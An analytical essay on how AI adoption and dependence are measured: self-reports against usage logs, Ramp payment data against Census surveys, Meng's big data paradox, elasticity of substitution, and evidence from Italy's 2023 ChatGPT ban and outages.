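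The numbers don't establish that students under-report their own AI use. If 60% of students used AI and everybody knew it, all of them could truthfully say that the average student uses AI. The answers about frequency are better evidence. Students typically said that their peers used AI four or five days a week, while the most common answer about themselves was zero to one day. But students may also overestimate their peers' use, as they often do with heavy drinking, so the study makes under-reporting plausible but doesn't measure it.

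Records of people's behavior allow a more direct test. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) studied people paid to answer researchers' questions on the website Prolific. Of the 504 participants they asked directly whether they had ever used AI to help with a study, 11.3% said yes.

Another 1,996 people took part in a list experiment, which lets people admit to something without revealing their own answer. Each person saw a list of statements and reported only how many were true. Some saw three harmless statements, and others saw the same three plus one about having used AI on a Prolific study. If the average count is 1.20 for the short list and 1.34 for the long one, about 14% of people counted the extra statement. The actual estimate was 14.2%, close enough to the result from asking directly that chance could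 explain the difference.

The researchers then examined the ChatGPT histories of 408 other Prolific workers, all of whom used ChatGPT at least weekly. They matched the time of each chat to the studies the worker was completing and found that 68.4% had used ChatGPT for help with a study at least once. About 63% of the survey respondents also used ChatGPT weekly. If they behaved like the 408, at least 43% of all respondents had used AI on a study, three to four times as many as admitted it.

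That estimate may be too high. The 408 workers had completed an average of about 1,750 studies each, which gave them many chances to use AI at least once. It also gave the AI model that decided which chats counted as help many chances to make a mistake. If the model wrongly flagged one study in 1,000, a worker with 1,750 studies would have an 83% chance of at least one false flag. Many workers may also have forgotten using ChatGPT, because most used it rarely. Only 13.5% of the 408 had used it on at least 2% of their studies, and help appeared in 1% of all the studies they completed. These errors have a larger effect when a survey asks whether someone has *ever* used AI, so questions about last week should be more reliable.

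The list experiment didn't reveal more AI use, but people may still have underreported it out of embarrassment. *The Social Desirability Atlas*, a review of research on social desirability bias, warns that techniques meant to reduce the bias can confuse people or make a question seem more sensitive. Workers on Prolific also have an unusual reason to hide AI use, because researchers pay them for their own answers. An office worker whose employer bought the chatbot has less reason to hide using it.

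Embarrassment can also reduce AI use itself. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 freelancers to categorize images. They gave an answer, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. When workers believed that an evaluator would see only their accuracy, they switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases. When they knew the evaluator would also see how often they switched, the rate fell to 26.2%, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. The workers had reason to worry. The evaluator influenced who got better-paid work, and when Almog later asked some of them to rate others, they penalized three additional uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong answer.

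### Pressure to claim more use

By contrast, Imas expects employees to overstate their use at companies that urge them to use AI. The same pair of questions could detect this, because people would report more use for themselves than for their colleagues. Gallup finds that employees whose managers actively support AI are nearly twice as likely to use it frequently, and calls manager support the strongest driver of adoption. Some of that difference could come from employees telling the pollster what their manager would like to hear.

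Executives have more reason than workers to exaggerate AI use, because investors and boards may treat it as a sign of efficiency. Allen notes that soon after chatbots became popular, executives probably underreported AI use because companies were worried about security. A rise in reported adoption since then could therefore reflect both greater use and greater willingness to report it.

Yotzov and colleagues surveyed both groups and found that senior leaders expected larger productivity gains from AI, and lower employment, than workers did. Leaders may know about plans they haven't shared with staff, or they may be repeating what they tell investors. Workers may not want to predict their own replacement. The gap doesn't show who is right, but it is a good reason not to average the two groups' forecasts together.

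### Surveys linked to usage logs

Linking survey answers to usage logs lets researchers compare what people say with what they do, and adds the user's job, which the logs lack. Bick and his co-authors found that OpenAI's classifier labeled more than 15% of chats as editing documents, although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations whose official task list includes editing. A lawyer polishing a contract is drafting legal documents, but the chat alone may look like editing. When the researchers compared the RPS with chat data from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, no two of the four sources had a correlation above 0.4 across tasks.

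For its June 2026 edition, Anthropic surveyed a random sample of Claude users and linked their answers to their sessions from mid-May to early June. It drew up to 20 sessions per person from its chat and agent products and dropped anyone with fewer than five, which left about 9,700 people. The survey covered their occupations and expectations, and the logs recorded how they used Claude. Those who handed over whole tasks most often were also the most optimistic about AI's effect on their pay and job security. Finding this required both sources. Anthropic can't rule out that enthusiasts are simply more willing to delegate.

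Small samples of sessions make the link between use and opinion imprecise. If a person automates half of their sessions, the share in a random sample of 20 could easily fall anywhere from 30% to 70%. These errors largely average out over 9,700 people, but they weaken the measured link.

Selection bias is harder to fix. About 30% of the linked respondents worked in computing and mathematical occupations, which account for 4% of US employment, and only 12% were women. Weighting could correct those proportions, but the sample would still exclude people who never use Claude, so it can't provide an adoption rate. Dropping infrequent users also removed many of the people whose use is shallow.

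The logs also cover only one company's products. Among the Prolific workers who shared their ChatGPT histories, 76.5% said they used another AI service more than once a month. Someone who does most of their work in ChatGPT and occasionally opens Claude would look like a light AI user in Anthropic's data.

Respondents to Anthropic's survey said AI could do a larger share of their work than the company observes Claude doing in their occupations. This gap doesn't prove that the logs miss a lot of use, because Anthropic asked what AI *could* do entirely on its own. The company also notes that its survey reaches heavier users and that not everyone in an occupation does every task.

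An employer could make a more complete link by joining a staff survey to its own records for every AI tool, including API accounts. The broker's dataset would then cover both the claims sorter and the writing assistants. But employees who know their manager can see the records may use AI less, like the freelancers Almog studied.

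## Reconciling payment figures with survey figures

Neither Ramp nor the Census Bureau publishes records for individual firms, so outsiders can't check whether a firm that pays for AI through Ramp also tells the bureau that it uses AI. They have to use published totals to explain the gap between the two adoption rates.

Ramp's rate was 55.9% in September 2026. The Census rate was 20.6% in May and June and had risen to 24.6% by early October. Ramp's September rate is 35 points above the earlier Census rate, but four of those points come from comparing different months. The other 31 must come from what the two sources count, the length of time they cover, the sizes and sectors of their firms, or the kinds of firm that become Ramp customers.

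### What counts, and for how long

Ramp counts firms that pay for AI, and the bureau counts firms that use it. If both covered the same firms, Ramp's rate should be lower, because many firms use free tools and probably few keep paying for tools that nobody uses. This difference therefore makes the gap between the two rates harder to explain.

Respondents who don't know whether their firm uses AI have the opposite effect. Assuming they still made up 10% of respondents in September 2026, counting them would put the Census rate between about 27% (if their firms used AI at the same rate as other firms) and 35% (if all their firms used it).

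The time windows also differ: Ramp's is a month and the Census Bureau's is two weeks. Doubling the window could double the rate only if different firms used AI in each half of the month, and most workers who use AI use it regularly. In November 2025, 40.7% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, and 35.2% had done so in the previous week. If firms are as regular as workers, even an unlimited window would raise the Census rate by less than four points. Ramp's window also misses firms on annual plans in 11 months out of 12, which lowers its rate.

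### Adjusting for size and sector

Reweighting corrects for a panel whose mix of firms differs from the country's. An analyst takes the panel's rate $r_c$ for each class of firm and averages the rates using $W_c$, that class's share of all US firms:

$$\text{reweighted rate} = \sum_c W_c\, r_c.$$

The table applies Ramp's September rates to the US mix of firm sizes, rounded from Allen's figures.

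| Size class | Ramp's rate | Share of US firms | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50.0% | 95% | 47.5 points |
| Medium | 62.5% | 4% | 2.5 points |
| Large | 65.7% | 1% | 0.7 points |
| All | 55.9% before reweighting | 100% | 50.7% after reweighting |

The correction removes about five of the 31 points. It cannot remove more than six, because a weighted average is never lower than its lowest component, and 50.0% of Ramp's small customers, the group with the lowest rate, pay for AI. Payment rates don't differ enough by size for Ramp's mix of customer sizes to matter much, even though the mix is unusual: its overall rate implies that only 53–62% of its customers are small.

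Allen's smallest size class includes firms with up to 49 employees, while Ramp's stops at 24. This mismatch matters little, because moving 1% of US firms from small to medium would raise the result by only an eighth of a point. The mix of firms within the small class is a more serious concern. About 57% of US firms have fewer than five employees, and Ramp acknowledges in *How Ramp data works* that most US firms are smaller than its typical customer. If Ramp's customers with three employees pay for AI less often than those with 20, the correction should be larger. There is little sign of such a pattern in the Census survey, where firms with one to four employees use AI about as often as those with 10 to 19.

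Sector matters more, because Ramp's rates vary more by sector than by size. The table compares them with the latest Census rates given earlier.

| Sector | Ramp, September 2026 | Census survey | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 60.9% | About 12%, late 2025 | 49 |
| Information | 79.9% | 39.7%, May 2026 | 40 |
| Finance and insurance | 73.7% | 33.9%, May 2026 | 40 |
| Retail trade | 49.9% | About 14%, May 2026 | 36 |
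| Accommodation and food | 33.0% | 8%, late 2025 | 25 |
| Health care | 42.5% | 25.3%, two weeks to November 1, 2026 | 17 |

Some of these gaps are several points too wide because the Census figures are older. But Ramp's rate is far higher in every sector, so the mix of sectors cannot explain the whole difference. Even among hotels and restaurants on Ramp, the share paying for AI is higher than the share of all US firms that use it.

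The mix of sectors explains less than about 14 points of the gap between Ramp's figure and the survey figures, unless the sectors missing from Ramp's table have very low rates. Ramp's rates would average 42% in an economy made up of equal numbers of shops, builders, health care providers and restaurants. The real economy also has banks and software companies, which raise the average.

Adding the size and sector corrections together would count some differences twice, because some sectors have more small firms than others. Ramp could avoid this by publishing a rate for each combination of size and sector. With its firm-level records, it could also use raking, which adjusts the firms' weights to match the US mix of sizes, then the US mix of sectors, and repeats until both match.

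Combining three extreme assumptions would nearly close the gap. If every "do not know" were a yes, the Census window were unlimited and the economy had only those four sectors, the rates would be about 40% and 42%. None of these assumptions is likely, and the calculation ignores free tools. Survey answers also cannot explain why Ramp's rate for small firms is three times Chase's, because both rates come from payments.

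### Who becomes a Ramp customer

Most of the remaining difference is probably due to selection within each size class and sector. For example, one dental practice with 12 employees might pay its bills by check, while another of the same size might have an office manager who enjoys trying new software and has moved the practice's spending to Ramp and bought an AI note-taking tool. Because both practices belong to the same size class and sector, reweighting uses the second to represent the first.

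Start-ups can't be the main cause of the gap, because Ramp says software start-ups make up less than 10% of its active customers. Even if they made up 10% and all of them paid for AI, the rate among the other customers would still be 51%. The selection must therefore extend to ordinary firms such as the second dental practice.

Researchers could measure this selection by linking Ramp's payment records to the Census Bureau's survey answers. About 117,000 businesses answered the bureau's AI supplement last winter, and about 1,600 of them would be Ramp customers if Ramp customers were as likely as other firms to take part. Comparing these firms' payments with their answers would show the effect of the definitions. Researchers could then measure the effect of selection by comparing the same answers with those of similar firms that don't use Ramp.

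### Meng's identity

A panel of 85,000 firms is not always more trustworthy than a survey with 20,000 answers, and the statistician Xiao-Li Meng derived a formula that shows when it is. Meng (2018) writes in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* that the work began when an agency asked whether to trust a 5% survey sample or administrative records covering 80% of a population.

Let $y_i$ be 1 if firm $i$ pays for AI and 0 if it does not, and let $R_i$ be 1 if the firm is in the panel. The panel contains a fraction $f$ of all firms. Then

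$$\bar{y}_{\text{panel}} - \bar{y}_{\text{all}} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between $R$ and $y$ across all firms, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $y$. For a yes-or-no question with a true rate of $p$, $\sigma$ is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$.

The proof starts from the panel's rate, which is the average of $R_i y_i$ divided by $f$, the average of $R_i$. Subtracting the true rate leaves the covariance of $R$ and $y$, divided by $f$. Because the standard deviation of $R$ is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$, that covariance equals $\rho\,\sigma\sqrt{f(1-f)}$, and dividing by $f$ gives the formula. The proof requires no assumption about how firms entered the panel.

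In a random sample, $\rho$ is close to zero, and it gets closer as the population grows. Meng compares this to tasting soup, where one spoonful is enough for a pot of any size if the soup is well stirred. When firms choose whether to take part, $\rho$ need not be close to zero, and a larger panel reduces the error only by covering a larger share of the population.

To apply the formula to Ramp, suppose that there are 6 million US firms with employees and that 30% of them pay for AI in a given month. The 30% is deliberately generous, since only 24.6% told the Census Bureau that they used AI at all, paid or free. Then $f$ is 85,000 divided by 6 million, or 1.4%, and Ramp's error is 55.9% minus 30%, or 25.9 points. The correlation that produces this error is

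$$\rho = \frac{0.259}{\sqrt{0.986/0.014}\times\sqrt{0.3\times0.7}} \approx 0.07.$$

A correlation of 0.07 is not negligible here, because the correlation could not exceed 0.18 even if every firm on Ramp paid for AI. A correlation of 0.07 would require firms that pay for AI to be three times as likely as other firms to use Ramp, which is a large difference but a believable one for a company that sells new finance software.

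Meng also defines an effective sample size, the number of randomly chosen firms that would give an equally large error on average. For a large population it is approximately

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{\text{error}^2} = \frac{0.21}{0.259^2} \approx 3.$$

A random sample of three US firms would estimate the share that pay for AI as accurately as Ramp's data on 85,000 firms. This equivalent sample size depends heavily on the assumed true rate, as the table shows.

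| Assumed share of US firms paying for AI | Ramp's error | Correlation | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 35.9 points | 0.11 | 1 |
| 30% | 25.9 points | 0.07 | 3 |
| 40% | 15.9 points | 0.04 | 9 |
| 50% | 5.9 points | 0.01 | 72 |

The number of US firms matters much less. With 5 million firms instead of the rounded 6 million, the correlation would be 0.074, and with 7 million it would be 0.063. The effective sample size would not change, because it depends only on the true rate and the error.

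If Ramp's customers were a random sample, the margin of error at 95% confidence would be a third of a percentage point. In the example, the actual error is nearly 80 times as large. Meng calls this the big data paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." For the 2016 US presidential election, he estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and saying so in a large survey. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people would be about as accurate as answers from 400 randomly chosen people.

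$\rho$ can't be calculated from the panel alone, because every firm in it has $R_i = 1$. Calculating it requires an outside measure of the true rate, and the Census survey is an imperfect one. The identity also applies to the survey, since only about 10% of firms answer. If 30% of firms used AI in September, the Census rate was 5.4 points too low. The survey would then be only as accurate as a random sample of about 72 firms, even though its $\rho$ would be only a tenth of Ramp's.

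The identity also assumes that the recorded values are correct. Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) object in *Big data, big problems* that $\rho$ is therefore hard to interpret when respondents give wrong answers. Payment data have the same problem. If 4% of Ramp's customers pay for AI only through contracts that Ramp can't see, the true rate among its customers is about 60%. Selection would then have caused an error of 30 points, partly offset by the missed contracts.

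### Lessons from vaccination surveys

Statisticians can rarely check a large biased sample against the truth, but they could for COVID-19 vaccination because governments counted the doses. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley et al., 2021) compared three surveys with the official count. By May 2021, a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points, and the Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey, with about 75,000 responses, overestimated it by 14. A survey by Axios and Ipsos with about 1,000 responses came close to the official count.

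The Household Pulse result is a warning for anyone who treats the bureau's business survey as the truth.

A small, carefully designed survey can go wrong too. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison in India. The Facebook survey overestimated vaccination by an average of 37 percentage points, and a telephone survey of randomly selected people by 14. Weighting the telephone survey by age, sex, education, income and other characteristics did not remove the bias. In Germany, *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 surveys with the official vaccination rate among people aged 18 to 59. The survey estimates ranged from 10.7 points too low to 17.8 points too high, and 29 of them differed significantly from the official rate.

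The critics had calculated that the American Facebook survey estimated the national vaccination rate no better than a random sample of 20 people would. Reinhart and Tibshirani, who helped run the survey, replied that they had designed it to detect local outbreaks and trends, not to estimate national levels. They tested how well it ranked the states by vaccination rate. In late March 2021 its ranking matched the official one only loosely, but states then had similar rates, and a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to do as well. By early May the two rankings agreed closely.

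The "three firms" calculation applies only to estimates of the share of all US firms that pay for AI. Even if Ramp's panel is almost worthless for estimating that share, it may still correctly show that finance companies pay for AI more often than restaurants do.

### When a biased panel still measures change

If a panel's rate is always 25 points too high, the error disappears when an analyst subtracts one month's rate from the next. Yang and colleagues tested this on the American Facebook survey. The median error was 12.8 points for the weekly vaccination rate, but 0.7 points for the change from one week to the next. The survey's effective sample size was 15 people for estimating the rate and about 10,000 for estimating the change.

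But small weekly errors can add up. Between early February and mid-May 2021, the official vaccination rate rose by about 46 percentage points. The Facebook survey showed a rise of about 56 points, because its overestimate grew from 5 points to 15. The survey's week-to-week changes were roughly right, but it overstated the rise over the whole period by about a fifth.

An adoption panel can misstate change even if selection stays exactly the same. Suppose that paying firms are always three times as likely as others to be on Ramp. If the true rate is $p$, the panel's rate is

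$$m = \frac{3p}{3p + (1-p)}.$$

| True rate | Panel's rate | True change | Change in the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 15% | 25.0% to 34.6% | +5 points | +9.6 points |
| 30% to 35% | 56.3% to 61.8% | +5 points | +5.5 points |
| 60% to 65% | 81.8% to 84.8% | +5 points | +3.0 points |

Such a panel overstates growth when adoption is rare and understates it when adoption is common. But the odds, meaning the number of firms that pay divided by the number that don't, are always three times as high in the panel as in the country. Comparing growth in the odds therefore removes this distortion.

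Measured in odds, Ramp's data and the Census survey show almost the same growth. Ramp's rate rose from 45.0% in November 2025, a figure implied by its December report, to 55.9% in September 2026. The Census rate rose from 17.3% to 24.6% over nearly the same period. Ramp's increase was larger in percentage points, at 10.9 against 7.3, but the odds rose by 55% on Ramp and 56% in the Census survey.

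Steady selection would produce this result, which makes the growth in adoption more credible than either estimate of its level. But the result doesn't prove that selection was steady. Given sampling error alone, the Census odds could have risen by anywhere from about 47% to 65%. The two sources also count different things, so a shift from free to paid tools could have offset some other change.

New customers could make Ramp's payment figures diverge from the survey figures. Ramp described its panel as more than 70,000 firms in June and now says more than 85,000. If 15,000 firms joined, they make up about 18% of the current panel. Suppose 65% of them pay for AI, compared with 55% of existing customers. Their arrival would raise the overall rate by 1.8 points, equal to three months of growth at September's pace, without any firm changing what it buys. If the new customers are instead more typical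 firms, which are less likely to pay for AI, they could hide real growth.

The correlation can also change over time. Ramp's software for managing token spending is most useful to firms with large AI bills. If it attracts these firms, selection will become stronger, and Ramp's rate will rise faster than the national rate. A campaign to recruit builders and churches would have the opposite effect.

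Ramp could help by publishing the change in AI adoption among firms that were customers in both months. This would remove the effect of new customers but also leave out newly founded firms, which adopt AI fastest. Readers would need both series, and a growing difference between them would suggest that the customer base was changing.

### How economists benchmark card data

Economists who use card payments to estimate household spending face similar problems, but they can check their estimates against official totals. Aladangady, Duque Gabriel and Wix (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Board, used records from over 350 million US credit cards in *Measuring Consumption with Credit Card Data*. Three parts of their method would also suit AI payments.

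They first adjusted the official consumption total to match what people buy with cards, by removing costs that rarely appear on a card, such as rent, cars and medical bills paid by insurers. The equivalent for AI would be to survey a random sample of employers about paying for AI in the past month. The current Census question is about using AI, not paying for it, so it is a poor match for Ramp's data.

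Growth in card spending explained 92% of the variation in monthly consumption growth between 2014 and 2026. Spending was measured as the average per active card, so that a rise in the number of cards would not look like a rise in consumption. The match was much weaker in some comparisons between states. In 2019, when consumption growth varied little from state to state, card spending explained none of the differences.

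Data from different companies vary in how closely they track consumption growth. Figures from the payment processor Fiserv explained 41% of the variation in that growth, and figures from the data company Verisk explained 84%. Over the same periods, the Federal Reserve's records, which combine 13 banks, explained 92% and 95%. Individual banks also diverged from the combined series at times, notably in 2016–17 and around 2022. These differences are a reason for caution about AI panels drawn from a single company, such as Ramp's.

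Their results also point to a possible problem with following a fixed group of firms. Among cards active in both years of a comparison, spending growth was usually close to zero or negative. Much of the match with official consumption figures came from cards entering and leaving the data, so removing new cards would have made the estimates worse. It is unknown whether the same is true of AI payments, which is another reason to publish both series.

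The card data followed consumption down in the spring of 2020 and back up. AI data have not yet faced as hard a test. Ramp's rate and the Census rate have both mostly risen over the past year, but two rates can rise together without measuring the same thing. A fall in AI adoption would be a much better test of whether they do.

### Checks against other sources

Company filings provide a check that is independent of payment records and surveys. In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) collected the annual reports that large listed companies must file with US regulators and may not legally falsify in any material way. The researchers extracted the paragraphs that mention AI and had a language model score each company from 1 (no sign of adoption) to 5 (AI deeply embedded across the business).

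They then averaged the scores by sector and compared them with the other two sources. The correlation with the Census survey was 0.76 for 2023–24. With Ramp, it was 0.72 in 2023, 0.82 in 2024 and 0.87 in 2025. The 2025 figure doesn't establish that Ramp is the more accurate source, because the Census comparison stops in 2024 and Ramp's correlation was below 0.76 in 2023 and above it in 2024.

The three sources therefore broadly agree on which sectors lead. This is good evidence for the ranking because the sources use very different methods and cover largely different companies, but it doesn't show how high adoption is. If Ramp's rate were exactly twice the true rate in every sector, the correlation would be the same. The sources' figures also can't be converted into one another. In the information sector, about 18% of firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI in production, while the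 average S&P 500 company scored 3.3 out of 5.

Adoption figures also depend on how strictly adoption is defined. Based on their filings, 21% of S&P 500 companies scored 4 or 5 in 2025, which requires AI in production with expected financial results, or deeper integration. A large company whose staff all use chatbots could score much lower, but it would still count as an adopter in the Census survey, and in Ramp's index if it paid for the chatbots on Ramp.

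Readers can also compare sources by considering who benefits from each result. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (Costa, 2026) compares surveys, Ramp's payment data and AI companies' own disclosures, and notes their publishers' financial interests. Two investors each published figures that favored the company they had backed. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that Anthropic had 40% of companies' spending on language models in 2025 and OpenAI 27%. Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, surveyed 100 executives at very large companies in January 2026 and found OpenAI's models in production at 78% of the companies and Anthropic's at 44%.

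Costa acknowledges that the sources measure different things, but argues that the remaining disagreement follows the publishers' interests. The evidence for that is weaker than it looks. Menlo estimated shares of spending, while Andreessen Horowitz counted companies, and both could be right if Anthropic had fewer customers who spent more. Ramp, which also counts companies, put OpenAI at 36.8% and Anthropic at 16.7% in December 2025. A separate panel of about 1,000 companies, which Costa describes as independent, put OpenAI near 85% and Anthropic near 55%. OpenAI therefore did have more customers than Anthropic last winter, as its investor Andreessen Horowitz had reported.

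## Measuring dependence by what is lost without AI

The most direct way to measure dependence is to observe organizations that have lost access to AI, but few researchers have been able to do that. Spending figures are much easier to find and would be a useful substitute if they tracked dependence.

### When spending predicts the loss

A theorem that the economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978 gives the conditions under which they can. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, write it for an efficient economy as

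$$d\log Y = \sum_i \lambda_i \, d\log A_i,$$

where $Y$ is total output, $A_i$ is the productivity of producer $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is that producer's sales divided by GDP. If AI providers' sales were 1% of GDP and a fault made the providers 10% less productive, national output would fall by about 0.1%.

A firm that buys sensibly keeps adding AI until the last dollar it spends adds only a dollar's worth of output. If it then loses a little AI, it can give up the uses that were barely worth their price. A firm that devotes 5% of its costs to AI therefore loses about 0.05% of its output if it loses 1% of its AI.

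The logic fails for large losses because most uses are worth more than they cost. The invented insurance broker, for example, avoids 300 hours of manual sorting each month. At an assumed wage of $30 an hour, that work would cost $9,000, more than 2,600 times the broker's $3.40 bill.

Baqaee and Farhi make this point about whole economies. Walmart and electricity production each have sales of roughly 4% of US GDP, so Hulten's theorem implies that the same shock to either would do the same damage. But a shock to electricity would do more, because most factories cannot run without it, while shoppers can go to another store. The theorem is a first-order approximation, so it treats each input's share of sales as fixed. When an input is hard to replace, its price rises faster than its quantity falls, so its share grows as it becomes scarce.

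A second-order approximation accounts for the growth in the input's share by, in effect, multiplying the shock by the average of the share before and after. For the oil shocks of the 1970s, this raised the estimated loss from 0.23% to 0.61% of world output, which implies that oil's share of sales more than quadrupled.

### A firm that spends 5% of its costs on AI

The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, is higher the more easily a firm can replace one input with others. With a constant elasticity, and with AI making up 5% of costs, the firm's output is

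$$Y = \left(0.05\,A^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + 0.95\,X^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}},$$

where $A$ is the amount of AI and $X$ is everything else, and both start at 1. When $\sigma = 1$, the formula becomes $Y = A^{0.05}X^{0.95}$.

Suppose the firm loses half its AI and $X$ stays the same. If $\sigma = 0.5$, the exponent on $A$ is $-1$, so output is $1/(0.05 \times 2 + 0.95) = 0.952$, a fall of 4.8%. The table gives the loss of output for other cases.

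| Elasticity of substitution | AI falls by 1% | AI falls by half | AI falls by 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05% | 2.9% | 6.7% |
| 1 | 0.05% | 3.4% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.05% | 4.8% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 0.05% | 9.5% | 73% |
| 0.2 | 0.05% | 13% | 79% |

The firm's AI bill is the same in every row. The bill is enough to predict the effect of losing 1% of the AI, but not the effect of losing 90%, when the damage could be anywhere from 7% to 79%.

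The formula becomes unrealistic when AI disappears completely. For any elasticity of 1 or less, it predicts zero output, although most firms managed without AI a few years ago and could go back to some version of their old methods. It also holds everything else fixed, so it leaves out any clerks the firm might hire.

Nobody has measured this elasticity for a typical firm. Demirer and colleagues' estimate of 0.25 describes how AI's output at one stage of software production combines with human effort at the next. It implies that reviewers cannot make up for missing code by reviewing harder. It doesn't show whether developers could write the code by hand, so it is not a basis for choosing a row of the table.

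Price changes don't reliably show how much firms depend on AI either. In Ramp's token sample, volume rose 37.1% in four weeks while the average price fell 20.6%. If the lower price had caused all of the growth, the elasticity would be about 1.4, and losing AI would do little harm. But much of the growth may have had other causes. Firms' response to falling prices also reflects how readily they find new uses for AI, whereas dependence is how badly they would manage without the existing ones.

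The elasticity also depends on what the firm loses. Baqaee and Farhi note that firms within a sector can usually replace one another, but whole sectors cannot be replaced by other sectors. Similarly, a company might barely notice the loss of one AI supplier but stop work if it lost them all. Anyone estimating dependence therefore has to specify which loss the estimate covers.

### Why AI can become harder to replace

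A firm's elasticity can fall over time. If it fell from 1 to 0.2 at the firm in the table, the damage from losing 90% of its AI would rise from 11% to 79%, but its invoices would not change.

Lost skills are one possible cause. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of research on AI and human skills, argues that "assisted performance is not retained competence." One study it covers measured how often doctors found precancerous growths in 1,443 colonoscopies performed without AI, 795 before their clinics introduced AI for spotting polyps and 648 afterwards. This is the right comparison for dependence because it tests people without the tool. But the study was observational, so other changes at the clinics could have affected the result, and it covered only one specialty and an older kind of AI.

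AI can also help people learn. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) studied Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT and found that losing access reduced developers' acquisition of new skills by 8.4%, measured by their use of programming languages that were new to them. A developer who could write in a new language only with a chatbot's help would still count as having gained a skill. AI may therefore widen the range of work people do while making them less able to do it without help.

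Staff cuts have a more obvious effect. The broker, for example, no longer has clerks to sort its emails. The Census supplement suggests that such cuts were still rare last winter.

Redesigned processes are easier to overlook. Suppose the broker starts promising customers a reply to every claim within an hour. Even if it had kept all its clerks and retrained them to work without the program, they could not reply fast enough by hand, because the broker has redesigned its service around the program's speed.

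### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on April 1, 2023, over privacy concerns and lifted the ban four weeks later. Several groups of researchers studied the ban with a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in Italy with the change over the same period in countries without a ban. ChatGPT was only four months old when the ban began, so their results can't be used to estimate dependence in 2026, but they help show what can go wrong with this kind of evidence.

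Three analyses of developers on GitHub reached different conclusions.

| Analysis | Users | Countries compared with Italy | Period | Effect of the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, first version | Over 8,000 | Austria, France | First two business days | Software releases fell by about 50% |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, second version | Over 36,000 | Austria, France, Spain | Four working days before and after | No overall fall for experienced users, and a rise for less experienced ones |
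| Bonabi and colleagues | 88,022 | France, Portugal | Eight weeks before, four during, four after | Code output fell by 6.4% |

The first version of the study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), reported a 50% fall in the share of users publishing a release. On an average day, 2.4% of the users who listed an employer or other organization published one, so the fall was 1.2 percentage points. Chance is a plausible explanation, because this was the only one of eight estimates for those two days that differed clearly from zero. The researchers suggested that developers had lost time setting up ways around the ban, such as virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location.

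Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, found that after Italy blocked ChatGPT, experienced developers there closed slightly fewer routine issues but did about as much work overall. Less experienced developers were about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two business days. The researchers attribute this increase to early ChatGPT's many programming errors, which beginners were slow to notice and fix.

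Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to Kreitmeir and Raschky studying only four days. Software projects go through cycles of design, coding and testing, so the damage may take longer to appear. That could explain why overall output held up at first and fell later, but it explains less well why beginners did more without ChatGPT in one study and gained the most from having it in the other. The studies also measured output differently. Kreitmeir and Raschky recorded whether a developer did anything productive that day, while Bonabi and colleagues combined new projects, saved changes and proposed changes into one measure. A longer study period also gives unrelated differences between countries, such as public holidays, more time to affect the results.

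The 6.4% is an average over all the Italian developers, including those who had never used ChatGPT. If a fraction $q$ of them used it and lost access, and nobody else was affected, then

$$\text{loss per affected user} = \frac{6.4\%}{q}.$$

If a fifth of the developers lost access, their output must have fallen by 32% to explain the overall drop. That seems too large an effect from losing an error-prone chatbot that had substitutes. Claude, Google's Bard and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot all still worked in Italy, and people could also reach ChatGPT through a VPN. Either ChatGPT was already very widespread among Italian developers, or something else contributed to the drop. The evidence that losing ChatGPT reduced output is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much it did.

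*The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) makes a tighter comparison, between Italian and foreign financial analysts who covered the same companies and so had the same news to work with. The Italians issued fewer earnings forecasts during the ban, and forecasts became less accurate. The researchers also checked the analysts' reports with AI-detection software, which indicated that the Italians had used AI less. The GitHub studies have no such check on individual developers. The effect of the ban was larger for analysts whose earlier reports looked more like AI writing.

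Share prices are much worse evidence of dependence. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), an early working paper, found that Italian companies with more exposure to generative AI underperformed those with less by around 9% during the ban. For a company valued at 15 times its yearly profit, a month's profit is about 0.6% of its value, so four weeks without a chatbot can't explain a 9% gap. Investors must have expected much longer restrictions, or the more exposed companies were doing badly for other reasons.

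### What happened to trading during outages

Outages are useful experiments because they start suddenly and affect everyone who uses the service. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) examined stock trading while ChatGPT was down. Volume on the New York Stock Exchange was about 6% below average during eight major outages between February and August 2023, according to Lee's *Accounting for AI in the stock market*.

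Eight events is a small sample, and trading volume varies for many reasons. The better evidence is that volume fell more for companies that had released news just before or during an outage. Losing ChatGPT should affect trading in those companies most if investors were using it to digest news.

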